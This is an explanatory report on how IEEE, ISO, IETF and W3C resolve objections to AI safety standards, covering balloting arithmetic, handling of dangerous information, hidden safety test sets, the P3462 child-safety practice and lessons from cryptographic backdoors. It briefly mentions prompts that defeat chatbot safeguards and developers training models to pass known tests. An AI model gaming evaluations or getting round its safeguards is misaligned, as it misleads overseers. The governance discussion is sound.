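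Consumer groups want larger changes. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls the European system "ill-equipped" to deal with the risks AI poses to consumers. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In her November 2026 decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency, but her suggestions do not oblige CEN and CENELEC to publish JTC 21's membership.

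### People with no organised interest

IEEE's one-third rule limits the size of the largest category but doesn't bring in people who are missing. Ten AI developers, ten companies that buy AI systems and ten academics would satisfy it, even if none of them had ever been refused a loan or a job by an algorithm. The *Standards Board Operations Manual* tells committees to take care that all classes of interest are represented "to the extent possible", so a committee can proceed if nobody from one of those classes comes forward.

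The four European seats also leave some people unrepresented. A refugee whose asylum claim is assessed with the help of AI does not fit well under consumers, workers, small businesses or the environment. Equinet, a network of public equality bodies, and 5Rights, a children's rights charity, take part in JTC 21 and may speak for some of these people, but they have no guaranteed seat. People affected by the most severe risks are even harder to represent. If a criminal used an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the victims would be whoever happened to be patients that day, and they would have had no reason to join a standards committee beforehand.

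The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests moving some of these questions out of the committee. The Commission could write its own specifications for safety and rights concerns that the harmonised standards do not cover, and a new benchmarking institute could take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers poorly. In February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to write such specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

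## How an objection becomes revised text

Members of an IEEE balloting group vote on a draft but cannot edit it. A member who votes against it can say what wording would change their vote, and the working group then has to answer in writing.

Suppose a draft standard on testing AI models contains this clause: "The developer shall have an outside laboratory red-team each model before release." One voter, an engineer at a small AI company, thinks the clause is too strict because few laboratories do this work and their fees would use up most of her company's testing budget.

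### Writing an objection that counts

The engineer can vote Approve, Do Not Approve or Abstain. Under IEEE SA's rules, a Do Not Approve vote should come with an objection and a proposed change, detailed enough for the group to see what wording would change the vote to Approve. A useful comment would name the clause, explain the shortage of laboratories, and propose a replacement, such as "The developer shall have people who did not build the model red-team it before release."

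She can also separate the comments that caused her vote from lesser ones, such as a request for a clearer diagram. In IEEE's balloting system, the comments that a negative vote depends on are labeled "Must Be Satisfied". Despite the label, the group has to answer such a comment but does not have to satisfy it. Under IEEE SA's *Balloting and Comment Resolution Process Guidelines*, the label can come off if she changes her vote to Approve or Abstain, but the comment stays in the file and still needs an answer.

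When the ballot closes, IEEE SA encourages the comment resolution group to talk to objectors, but the group may not pressure them. For example, it should not discourage a negative vote by warning that the vote would end the project, and it cannot promise to fix the problem in a later edition.

### Accepted, Revised or Rejected

The comment resolution group gives every comment one of three dispositions:

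- Accepted: the group makes exactly the change that the voter proposed. It does not have to explain why.
- Revised: the group agrees at least in part, but makes a different change. It must describe the change in enough detail for voters to understand it and for the editor to carry it out.
- Rejected: the group does not make the change, and must explain why.

In the invented case, the group might mark the engineer's comment Revised and write: "Before release, the developer shall have the model red-teamed by people who did not build it and do not report to its manager." A small company could meet this requirement with its own staff, and the testers would still have some independence.

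The group can reject a comment because it disagrees, because the comment is out of scope or too vague, or because another part of the draft already covers the point. It cannot reject a comment merely because the voter proposed no wording, but it can do so if its own members fail to agree on a change. This gives the existing text an advantage, since it stays as it is unless the objector brings the group to agreement.

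The clearest public examples come from the committees that write IEEE's networking standards. IEEE 802.3's *IEEE P802.3cg D2.3 Physical Layer Specifications and Management Parameters* (2019), a file of comments whose submitters were not satisfied with the response, records a voter's objection to a sentence in a draft Ethernet standard. The sentence required a device's control interface to work again within half a second of a reset. The voter called the limit untestable, said that nobody had specified one before, and asked the group to delete the sentence. The group rejected the comment, replying that this was a standard requirement for resets and citing several other clauses. The objection came in a working group ballot, which precedes the formal IEEE SA ballot, but comments and answers take the same form in both. An AI safety group would often find it harder to give such an answer, because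 it has few earlier standards to cite.

IEEE 802's *Comment resolution for P802-REVc* shows that another networking group posted its answers to comments from a formal ballot as a spreadsheet and a PDF. For AI projects, only the outcomes seem to be public. Minutes from IEEE SA (2025) record a recommendation to approve P7003, on algorithmic bias. A list of recommendations from IEEE SA (2024) shows how the final review committee voted on P3307, which adopts another organisation's specification for connected self-driving vehicles. Ten members favoured approval, two opposed it and two abstained. No public record seems to show which clauses of either draft the voters had objected to, or what the working groups changed in response.

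### Counting the votes

IEEE applies three numerical tests to a ballot:

- Return rate = ballots returned ÷ size of the balloting group. It must be at least 75%.
- Approval rate = approve ÷ (approve + do not approve with comment). It must be at least 75%.
- Abstention rate = abstentions ÷ ballots returned. It must be below 30%.

If too few people have voted by the closing date, the first ballot can stay open for up to 60 more days. If there are still too few votes after that, the ballot fails.

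Suppose the standard on testing AI models has a balloting group of 60 people, and 51 of them return ballots.

| | First ballot | After redrafting |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 30 | 36 |
| Do not approve, with comments | 14 | 8 |
| Do not approve, without comments | 3 | 3 |
| Abstain | 4 | 4 |
| Return rate | 51/60 = 85% | 51/60 = 85% |
| Abstention rate | 4/51 = 7.8% | 4/51 = 7.8% |
| Approval rate | 30/44 = 68.2% | 36/44 = 81.8% |

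The first ballot meets the return and abstention tests but fails on approval. The working group then rewrites the clause about laboratories, and six of the 14 objectors change their votes to Approve. The draft passes with eight people still opposed.

The group needed only three of the six, which would have brought approval to 33/44, or exactly 75%. Persuading four objectors to abstain would also have been enough, since 30/40 is 75% too.

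The three people who objected without comments gave up most of their influence. If each had written a comment, approval would have started at 30/47, or 63.8%, and the group would have needed to win over six objectors instead of three.

If all 60 people vote, an interest category with the permitted 20 members can block a draft by voting together. When all 20 object with comments, approval is 40/60, or 66.7%, and the draft fails. To pass a text of its own, the category would need 25 of the other 40 voters.

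### Finding wording that fewer people oppose

A working group that has to win votes can change a requirement in several ways. The table applies six of them to the invented clause.

| Change | Possible result | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Require an outcome instead of a method | "The developer shall show that the model resists at least 95% of the attacks in a named test set." | An outsider's judgement, and any attack missing from the test set |
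| Turn "shall" into "should" | "The developer should have an outside laboratory red-team each model." | The obligation, for every developer |
| Add a level or condition | "…shall have an outside laboratory red-team each model that can write and run its own code." | Outside tests of all other models |
| Offer options | "…shall use an outside laboratory or a separate internal team." | Outside tests wherever the internal team is cheaper |
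| Move the text to an informative annex | An annex describes how an outside laboratory might test a model. | The obligation, and the status of a recommendation |
| Issue a trial-use standard | The clause stays as it is, but the standard expires after three years. | Permanence |

The engineer objected that laboratories were scarce and expensive. Changing "shall" to "should" would deal with that, but it would also release large companies that can easily afford a laboratory. Adding a condition is more precise, because it can exempt the developers with the problem and keep the requirement for the models that worry people most. The condition is difficult to choose, because voters who have stopped arguing about laboratories may start arguing about which models count as dangerous.

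Requiring an outcome is attractive where people agree on how to measure it, because developers can then find cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety. In AI safety, some of the measurements NIST reviewed in 2024 were not ready to standardise. A group without a reliable measure can still redraft the requirement, but several of the remaining options weaken it.

IEEE can issue a trial-use standard when a technology is very new, when a committee wants wider comment before writing a permanent standard, or when many negative votes have proved impossible to resolve. The trial standard stays in force for at most three years. Users can send comments until a published cutoff date at least 12 months before it expires. The committee can then start a project for a full standard, but can't ballot it until after the cutoff. If the trial runs for three years with the latest permitted cutoff, developers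 have two years to report their experience and the committee has one year to ballot a replacement.

A trial-use standard would suit a clause on red-teaming, since two years of use could show whether enough laboratories exist. But it must pass the same ballot as any other standard, so it helps only if some objectors will accept for three years what they would not accept permanently. It is also awkward as a last resort, because a group that wants to switch after balloting has begun must end the ballot and get a modified project authorization request. Some trial-use projects never produce a standard. In May 2025, according to minutes from IEEE SA (2025), the New Standards Committee recommended withdrawing the project authorization request for one on quantum algorithm design.

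### Sending the changes back to the voters

After redrafting, the group holds a recirculation, which lasts at least 10 days. The voters see every substantive change, along with the exact text of each unresolved objection, the name of the person who made it, and the group's response. They can change their votes, and people who missed the first ballot can take part.

Recirculation gives a lone objector some influence. If the group had rejected the engineer's comment with a poor explanation, the other 59 voters could have read both, and some who had approved the draft might have changed their votes.

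Before a draft reaches 75% approval, voters can comment on any part of it. After that, they can comment only on changed text, text affected by the changes, and text that is the subject of an unresolved objection. This limit stops people from reopening settled questions in every round, but it could cause problems in a fast-changing field. Suppose a researcher publishes a new way to defeat a model's safeguards after the draft has reached 81.8% approval, and a voter asks for an extra test in a clause that nobody has disputed. The group can treat the comment as out of scope and keep it for a possible future revision, or it can add the test, which requires another recirculation.

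A negative vote with a new objection within the permitted scope also requires another round. Balloting ends when a recirculation brings no comments, or when no new Must Be Satisfied comments are left to resolve and the group rejects all the other new technical comments, so that the text stops changing. The group then tells the remaining objectors how it answered them and that it plans no more rounds. IEEE SA says it moves on because it has "an obligation to the majority" to publish quickly.

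### Final review and appeals

The finished file goes to the Standards Review Committee (RevCom), which advises the IEEE SA Standards Board on whether to approve the standard. RevCom receives every unresolved negative vote, with the voter's reasons and the group's replies. IEEE SA lets objectors attend the meeting and present their views. A RevCom member who disagrees with the committee's recommendation can attach a statement.

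Even a mainly procedural review can affect the text. In September 2023 RevCom recommended disapproving P1932.1, a draft on sharing radio spectrum in mobile networks. According to minutes from IEEE SA (2023), the group needed to add the changes that the comment responses listed as already made, then recirculate the draft. Without that check, voters might have approved the draft because of changes it didn't contain.

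An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal, but must first use the appeals process of the standards committee that sponsors the project. If that fails, the objector has 30 days to send a written case to the Standards Board. The board's appeals officers can dismiss a case that has no apparent basis. Otherwise, a panel of three board members with no direct involvement hears it, and at least two of them must be acceptable to each side.

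The panel considers only procedure. The engineer has a right to an answer, so she could win if the group had never answered her comment. She could not win by showing that its answer was technically wrong, and she has no right to have someone independent check it. If her complaint were purely technical, the officers would return it and advise her to raise it as a ballot comment, which by then might be too late.

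### How ISO and the IETF handle the same objection

ISO and IEC use different tests at different stages. While a committee is still discussing a draft, its chair judges whether there is consensus. Under the joint procedures, opposition counts as "sustained", the term used in the definition of consensus, only if an important part of the interests concerned stated it at minuted meetings and kept to it (ISO/IEC, 2026). The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve such opposition, but they can record it and carry on if it remains, and the objectors can appeal. If the chair is unsure whether there is consensus on a revised draft, a two-thirds vote can settle it.

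Once a draft goes to a formal ballot of national bodies, the votes decide whether it passes, even if there is sustained opposition. Two thirds of the committee's participating members must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. As at IEEE, abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

If 21 participating members voted for a draft and nine voted against it, the draft would have 70% approval and would fail at IEEE. It would also fail at ISO if nobody else voted, because 30% of the votes would be negative. But national bodies that are not participating members can also vote. If ten of them supported the draft, only nine of the 40 votes, or 22.5%, would be negative, and the draft would pass at ISO.

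A national body that will approve a draft only if the committee changes a clause has to vote no and give technical reasons. At the last ballot the committee can no longer make technical changes, so if the draft is approved, it keeps any comments for the next review. If the draft fails, the committee can revise it, cancel the project, or publish the draft as a Technical Specification, an intermediate document that ISO also uses when a committee cannot settle the technical issues in time.

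In the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic protocols, the chair of a working group looks for "rough consensus" rather than holding a vote. The IETF has no members, so there is no defined group of people entitled to vote. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the group must address every objection but need not accommodate it by changing the text to satisfy it. An objection counts as addressed if the group has considered it seriously and answered it with good reasons, even if the objector is still unhappy.

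Resnick illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, a hundred people support a protocol, and a few warn that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down. If nobody answers them, there is no consensus. In the other, an engineer loses an argument about which algorithm to use and gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues, to write in support. If none of them can say what was wrong with the group's answer, the chair can still declare rough consensus.

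The IETF approach could give a different result in the invented ballot. An IETF chair would ask whether any of the eight remaining objectors had found a flaw that nobody had dealt with, and one such flaw would be enough to hold up the draft. However, 20 developers voting together on a weak objection could block an IEEE draft but not an IETF one.

An IETF chair has the hard job of judging which technical arguments are good, while an IEEE chair can rely on a vote count. The IETF's main safeguard is its appeals process, which always accepts a technical error as grounds for appeal. Chairs may need that check most in AI safety, where experts often disagree about which arguments are good.

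*Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026) proposes tighter rules, which the IETF has not adopted. A chair could set aside an objection if it does not bear on the merits, or if it identifies a real problem that matters less than the faults of the alternatives. After a full discussion, the chair would have to explain either decision. In the second case, the chair would also have to name the alternatives, which always include leaving out the disputed clause and postponing the decision.

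Nottingham and Resnick argue that a body using ISO's definition would find no consensus if a well-founded objection remained. ISO's practice seems closer to the IETF's than this suggests, since ISO's leaders can record sustained opposition and continue, and ISO disregards such opposition in formal ballots. The proposal differs more clearly from ISO's practice in requiring the chair to explain why the objection was rejected.

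The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes web standards, tells its groups to prefer the proposal that draws the weakest objections, even over one with a large majority and a few strong objectors (quoted in Nottingham). IEEE's count gives strong and weak objections equal weight, because a voter who fears a disaster and a voter who dislikes a definition each cast one negative vote. W3C also distinguishes resolving a formal objection, by finding a solution that nobody objects to, from deciding it, by upholding or overruling it. In the invented ballot, the redraft resolved six objections and the count decided the other eight.

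The IETF already applies rough consensus to one AI topic. Its AI Preferences (AIPREF) Working Group is developing ways for website owners to specify how AI systems may use their content, and it confirms decisions on its mailing list, according to the group's *An Unofficial Guide to Participating in the IETF*. When IETF groups compare proposals, they can also consider "running code", meaning evidence from working implementations. Similarly, several developers could try a test proposed for a safety standard before the vote. It is harder to imagine such a trial for a rule about who in a company must approve a release.

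### Does compromise weaken the text?

Resnick reports that people increasingly left IETF groups thinking that consensus had produced "horrible compromises to satisfy everyone's pet peeve". He distinguishes engineering compromises, such as giving up some speed to save power, which a good standard needs, from bargains between people. If two members each drop a valid objection to the other's clause, both clauses go into the standard with their faults. Problems also go unfixed when an objector gets tired and gives up, though the chair sees agreement in both cases.

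IEEE's threshold gives groups some temptation to bargain. In the invented ballot, the group was three votes short, and changing "shall" to "should" might have been the quickest way to get them. The group would not have had to show that the new clause protected people as well as the old one. However, supporters of the stronger clause would see the change during recirculation. If the weaker clause won over six objectors but four earlier supporters switched to voting against the draft and gave reasons, approval would be 32/44, or 72.7%, and the draft would fail again. Weakening a clause is therefore risky while its supporters are paying attention, but some may stop paying attention during a long ballot with several rounds.

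Defenders of the process can reply that having to record reasons improves the text. The Ethernet group kept a firm time limit because it could explain why the limit belonged there. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, objectors got the European committee to depart from the international text where EU law required it. Revising a clause also does not always weaken it. If there really were too few laboratories to test every model, the original clause would have led developers to ignore the standard, and a version they could follow might well make more models safer.

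This reply is convincing when the reasons are good and other people can check them. IEEE's rules guarantee neither, since "we could not reach consensus" is an acceptable reason for rejecting a comment. In an AI ballot, the voters and RevCom can read the answers, but outside researchers apparently cannot. Anyone can buy the draft that goes to ballot, compare it with the published standard, and count how often "shall" became "should". But without the comments, they could not tell whether a change fixed a real problem or was made only to win a few votes.

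## Handling dangerous information in an open process

Outside researchers may struggle to find the objections to an AI draft, but everyone in the balloting group can read them, and IEEE does not vet its voters. This access is a risk when an objection depends on dual-use information, which helps defenders or researchers but could also help someone cause serious harm.

Suppose a draft standard contains a test of whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon. A voter can prove the test is too easy because a model that passed it later gave her a dangerous answer. If she leaves the answer out of her comment, the working group may reject the comment for lack of evidence. Attaching it would give her a strong case for a better test, but if the group doesn't satisfy her, the full text of her objection, including the answer, will go to every voter in the recirculation.

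### What the rules say about confidential material

Contributors to an IEEE standard cannot submit dangerous information in confidence. The IEEE SA Standards Board and its committees will not consider any material that recipients must keep confidential. Even a confidentiality notice at the bottom of an email is enough to exclude it. The rule exempts IEEE's own copyrighted material, such as drafts, and privileged letters to or from IEEE's lawyers, but not dangerous content.

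The rule applies to the board and its committees, such as NesCom and RevCom, and does not mention working groups. In theory, a working group could agree to read something in confidence, but other rules would make it hard to keep the material confidential. Its meetings are open, and IEEE SA staff can request any document connected with the project and must receive it within 20 days. RevCom also has to see the comments behind every unresolved negative vote, so a confidential objection could fail at the last stage even if the working group had accepted it.

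Only an officer responsible for an IEEE meeting may record it or produce a transcript, and any AI tool used for this needs IEEE's approval. Other people can still take notes and repeat what they hear. IEEE's lawyers must give written approval before any public statement about safety, so a committee that discovers a serious danger can't warn the public on its own.

ISO and IEC are somewhat more private in the early stages. They circulate working drafts to committee members and national bodies, and the public normally sees the text only at the enquiry stage, when ISO also sells the draft. However, a working draft can pass through dozens of national mirror committees before then, and their members need no security clearance. Neither ISO nor IEEE appears to have a routine way to hide one clause of a draft from some of the people who vote on it.

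### Export rules that reward publication

US export controls apply to technical knowledge as well as to goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, an American engineer who explains a controlled technique to a foreign colleague may be exporting it, even if both are in the United States. Published information is mostly exempt, and "published" includes information that anyone can buy or hear at a meeting open to the interested public.

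This became a practical problem for standards committees in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to send controlled technology to a company on that list, and many were unsure whether their engineers could still discuss technical proposals on committees that included Huawei staff. In June 2020 the department allowed them to share lightly controlled technology with Huawei for standards work. In September 2022 it extended the permission to other listed companies and to some encryption technology, provided participants intended the resulting standard to be published.

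The rules therefore make it easier to share information for an open standard than for a secret one. That suits Wi-Fi but helps little with the biological weapons test. A contributor may still need a licence for more tightly controlled technology, and many of the things that worry AI safety researchers may not be on a control list. For example, a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards could be dangerous without being a controlled technology. The contributor would then have to decide whether to bring it to a meeting.

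### Ways to write the standard without the dangerous part

A working group can leave the subject out, as P3953 does by excluding malicious use. This is the safest choice for the document, but it gives developers no help with the risk. The group could instead leave out only the examples, requiring safeguards against a kind of misuse without describing a successful attack, but voters would then find it hard to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

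A standard that specifies a process can leave out some dangerous information. It might say, "The developer shall have qualified biologists assess whether the model gives meaningful help with a weapon, and shall record their method and conclusion." NIST AI 800-1, the US guidance on misuse, also focuses on what a developer should do and leaves out the content of dangerous tests. But one company could hire three leading specialists for a month while another hired a recent graduate for an afternoon, and both might claim to conform. Specifying a result, such as a maximum failure rate, makes companies easier to compare, but someone still has to write the test that measures it.

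ISO 20688-2, published in 2024, is an example of the process approach from biotechnology. It mainly covers how companies that make synthetic genes to order should control production and quality, but it also includes biosecurity provisions for screening orders and customers. The standard does not need to specify which genetic sequences are dangerous, because governments already list controlled organisms and specialists maintain screening databases. They can update these without waiting for a new edition of the standard.

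AI developers have no comparable official list of dangerous model outputs. A working group that copied the ISO approach would have to specify who should write the list and who could see it. Even in biotechnology, the protection depends on the quality of each supplier's database, which a reader can't judge from the standard.

#### Hidden tests

A trusted third party can keep the test questions secret while publishing the method and the results. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that writes benchmarks, does this with AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots that it released in December 2024. The test has about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Developers can practise on half of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the other half hidden for official testing. Specially trained AI models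 check whether each answer breaks the published rules.

MLCommons hides the test prompts mainly so that developers cannot train their models to pass, but hiding them can also keep dangerous questions from spreading. A standard could name the test and set a passing score without publishing any of the prompts.

A developer who gets a bad grade cannot check the hidden prompts. To get AILuminate's top grade, a model must break the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its answers, which means fewer than 12 bad answers to 12,000 prompts. One badly worded prompt or one mistake by the judging models could therefore change the grade. The average can also hide a weakness on one hazard. If the prompts were divided equally among the 12 hazards and a model's 11 bad answers all concerned weapons, it would fail about 1.1% of the weapons prompts and still get the top grade. Results for each hazard help reveal such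 weaknesses, but outsiders still have to trust the keeper's choice of prompts.

A balloting group could reduce the problem by voting on the rules for the hidden test. The rules might specify which hazards the prompts must cover, how many experts must review them, how a developer can dispute a result, and how often the keeper must replace old prompts. Voters could debate these rules in public without seeing the prompts.

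#### Closed forums

Some discussions have to include the dangerous details. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their most advanced models. An engineer who finds a way around one company's safeguards can warn the other members without making the method public.

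Such a forum can move quickly, and its members have the most relevant evidence. But academics, small developers and the people at risk have no vote in it. If an IEEE working group adopted a requirement because a closed industry forum recommended it, the one-third limit on each interest category would still apply to the ballot, but most voters would be taking the evidence on trust. They would find it even harder to trust a recommendation that a safeguard was unnecessary, since the companies in the forum would save money if the voters agreed.

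A closed group could instead give the open committee a short summary that contains no dangerous detail. For the biological weapons test, it might name five specialists who had examined a model's answers, report that four of them thought the proposed test too easy, and describe the kind of stronger test they recommended. IEEE's rules would let RevCom consider the summary as long as it carried no confidentiality condition. The voter in the example could cite it in her comment, and the working group would have to explain why it disagreed with the four specialists.

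### P3462 and the law on child abuse material

The main AI example of an open committee working on a subject like this is the working group for P3462, IEEE's recommended practice on child safety in generative models. The practice is meant to stop people from using AI to create child sexual abuse material. Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology to detect such material, led the effort to set up the working group. IEEE authorized the project on 21 March 2024.

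The scope covers text, images, video and audio, and both open and closed models, and divides a model's life into development, deployment and maintenance. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and companies including AWS AI, Hugging Face and Stability AI, uses the same three stages. For each, it lists safeguards, further opportunities, and ways the safeguards might cause problems later. The working group could therefore draw on a substantial public account of possible safeguards when it began.

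Much of what developers have learned since then is also safe to publish. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a progress report on the companies' commitments, warns that general filters for adult content can miss child abuse material in training data, and that removing such material doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce it. It also calls on sites that host other people's models to check them before making them available. A developer can act on this advice without seeing an illegal image or learning how an offender would make one.

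The report gives some evidence that the safeguards are useful. Companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, and platforms removed hundreds of models built to create abuse imagery. Thorn takes this as proof that the approach works when companies apply it rigorously. However, the companies supplied the data, and Thorn did not verify it independently. The number of blocked attempts is also weak evidence of how many succeeded.

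#### When running the test is a crime

The most direct way to check a model's safeguards against producing child sexual abuse images would be to ask it for them. In the UK, a developer who did this could commit a crime, because the law prohibits creating or possessing such images by any method. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, a statement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

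Criminal law limits what any standard can recommend, and no committee can remove that limit by redrafting. If P3462 recommended direct testing, a British company might be unable to follow it legally, but if it recommends only indirect tests, a company could follow every recommendation and still not know whether its model would produce illegal images.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an exception, an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child protection organisations to test models under strict conditions. A government press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), names the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as a possible tester. The proposal would also let organisations check safeguards against extreme pornography and intimate images made without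 consent. A group of experts would help design rules to prevent leaks and protect the researchers, who might have to look at distressing material.

Authorised testing would work like a hidden test set, except that the law would determine who may hold the contents. A standard could then recommend that developers have an authorised organisation test their models, where one exists, and publish only whether each model passed. Thorn likewise argues that independent testers find problems that a company's own staff miss, and wants governments and companies to cooperate so that this testing can happen lawfully. But the recommendation would be harder to apply in countries without a legal exception for such testing, which is awkward for a standard intended for developers everywhere.

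#### The ballot and the protocol

The P3462 working group voted in September 2025 to send its draft to ballot. A year later, IEEE's *22-Sep-2026 RevCom Agenda* (2026) listed the second draft among 84 proposed standards for a two-hour teleconference. RevCom's members also review documents before they meet, but they mainly check procedure rather than search for dangerous details that the voters missed.

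The outcome is not yet public. In late October 2026, the IEEE Computer Society project list still showed P3462 on the September agenda, with no decision recorded. RevCom may have recommended approval or asked for more work.

Meanwhile, Thorn (2025) announced on 17 December 2025 that it had written a safety protocol with AISI that extended Thorn's earlier principles and aligned with "ongoing standardization efforts".

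| | IEEE P3462 | Thorn and AISI protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it | An open working group that Thorn led the effort to establish | Thorn and AISI, with input from industry and child protection organisations |
| Who decides the text | A balloting group, followed by the IEEE SA Standards Board | Thorn and AISI |
| Main audience | People who develop, deploy and maintain generative models | Developers, hosting platforms and other intermediaries |
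| Progress | Authorized in March 2024, at final review in September 2026 | Published in December 2025 |
| Obligation | Voluntary recommendations | Voluntary recommendations |

The two are easy to confuse because the protocol's title includes "recommended practice", which is also the name of an IEEE document class. The protocol did not go through an IEEE ballot. Its title is given as *Recommended Practice for AI-G CSEA Prevention* in a question in the British Parliament, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The questioner asked whether the government would make the recommendations mandatory for all AI developers. In reply, in January 2026, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, pointed to existing criminal law and to the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to find and remove this material.

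The protocol gave developers something to use at least nine months before IEEE could approve its document, which is an advantage when the problem is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024, although the number of images and videos fell slightly. However, the protocol had a head start because it built on principles that Thorn had already published and on what Thorn had learned since.

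AISI is also better placed to handle sensitive evidence. It works with the Home Office and is studying in detail how offenders create and exchange abuse material, and it can turn its findings into guidance without showing the evidence to an open committee. It plans to look beyond pre-release checks because offenders keep trying to misuse models after release, especially models they can run on their own computers. This is one reason the protocol includes advice for hosting platforms. The protocol also lists unsolved problems, such as how to detect abuse material reliably in training data.

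An engineer at a hosting platform who thought a recommendation was impractical would have a stronger position at IEEE, where they could vote and would have a right to a written answer. Child safety may be an easier subject for both processes than most AI risks, because nearly everyone agrees on the harm and few legitimate users need what the safeguards block. Biology is harder because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to ask a question that would be alarming from someone else.

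Thorn had a large part in both documents, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than it appears. It also gave NIST early advice on AI 100-4, a report on the risks of synthetic content. If Thorn had overlooked a way of misusing models, all three documents might omit it.

### What secrecy did to trust in cryptography

Cryptographers have long written public standards for protecting secrets. Since the nineteenth century, they have tried to design ciphers that remain secure even if an enemy knows everything about them except the key. A committee can therefore publish the whole method and invite strangers to attack it, while each user keeps a key private. The approach works badly when someone contributes part of the method and won't explain where it came from.

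#### Dual_EC_DRBG

In 2006 NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and helps protect American communications, had promoted it. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers may be able to read the encrypted messages.

The method depended on two constants. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a matching secret that made the output predictable, but they could not tell whether anyone had. In September 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later removed it from its guidance.

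Public comment had not prevented this. Researchers reported other weaknesses in the method before NIST published the final version, but NIST kept it. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) recounts that someone drafting a related standard asked in 2004 where one of the method's constants came from. A colleague answered that the NSA had rejected a more transparent way of generating it and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. ISO and IEC, which adopt standards by vote, also included the method in an international standard in 2005.

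The failure suggests that when contributors cannot explain where a requirement or a test came from, an AI committee should treat that as an unresolved technical objection, even if nobody has found a fault. Under IEEE's rules, a voter could raise such an objection, but the committee could outvote her.

#### Simon and Speck

The NSA's reputation affected its next proposals. In 2013 it published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with little computing power, and later asked ISO and IEC to standardise them. Delegates from several countries, including some American allies, were suspicious. Ashur and Luykx, who took part in the discussions, report in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of the Simon and Speck Block Cipher Families* (2021) that the experts asked for the reasoning behind the design and found the answers inadequate. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but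 the committee abandoned the project in 2018.

Nobody had publicly broken the full Simon and Speck ciphers. The objectors could not show that the ciphers were unsafe, only that the NSA had given them too little reason to believe the ciphers were safe. Refusing the ciphers may have deprived users of two efficient options, but it was a reasonable response after Dual_EC_DRBG. But later in 2018, a different ISO and IEC committee published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags. A contributor who loses an argument in one committee can sometimes succeed in another, so a single committee's refusal may not keep something out.

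#### The curve seeds

The NSA supplied the "seed" numbers used to generate several elliptic curves for a US standard adopted in 2000. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects that software uses to create digital signatures and agree on keys. The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from, and some cryptographers suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves it could break.

Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that one of its AI models had worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. Earlier searchers had followed an NSA employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

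The finding makes a backdoor much less plausible. A short note explaining the choice in 2000 could have prevented more than twenty years of worry. Secrecy seems to have protected nothing in this case, and it made a probably honest choice look dishonest.

Hidden AI tests could attract the same suspicion, especially if one company's models do unexpectedly well. The organisation that keeps the tests can publish how it chose the questions and who reviewed them. Before testing begins, it can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the test file. An auditor who is later shown the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. This check can be done without making the questions public, but it would not show that they were good.

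### The dispute over weaknesses found by AI

In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's summary of the story. The agency reportedly wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

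The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

There is a good case for some delay. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that makes the program, then publishes the details once a fix is ready. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 gives companies guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities. But thousands of products may use the same cryptographic standard, and replacing it can take decades. Researchers announced a serious weakness in SHA-1, a widely used hash function, in 2005, and NIST's deadline for retiring it completely is the end of 2030. Publishing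 a practical attack long before people can switch would help criminals and spies more than it helped users.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argues for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She reasons in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a Chinese or Russian group can find the same weakness with its own AI model, an American pause would leave users exposed without keeping the weakness secret.

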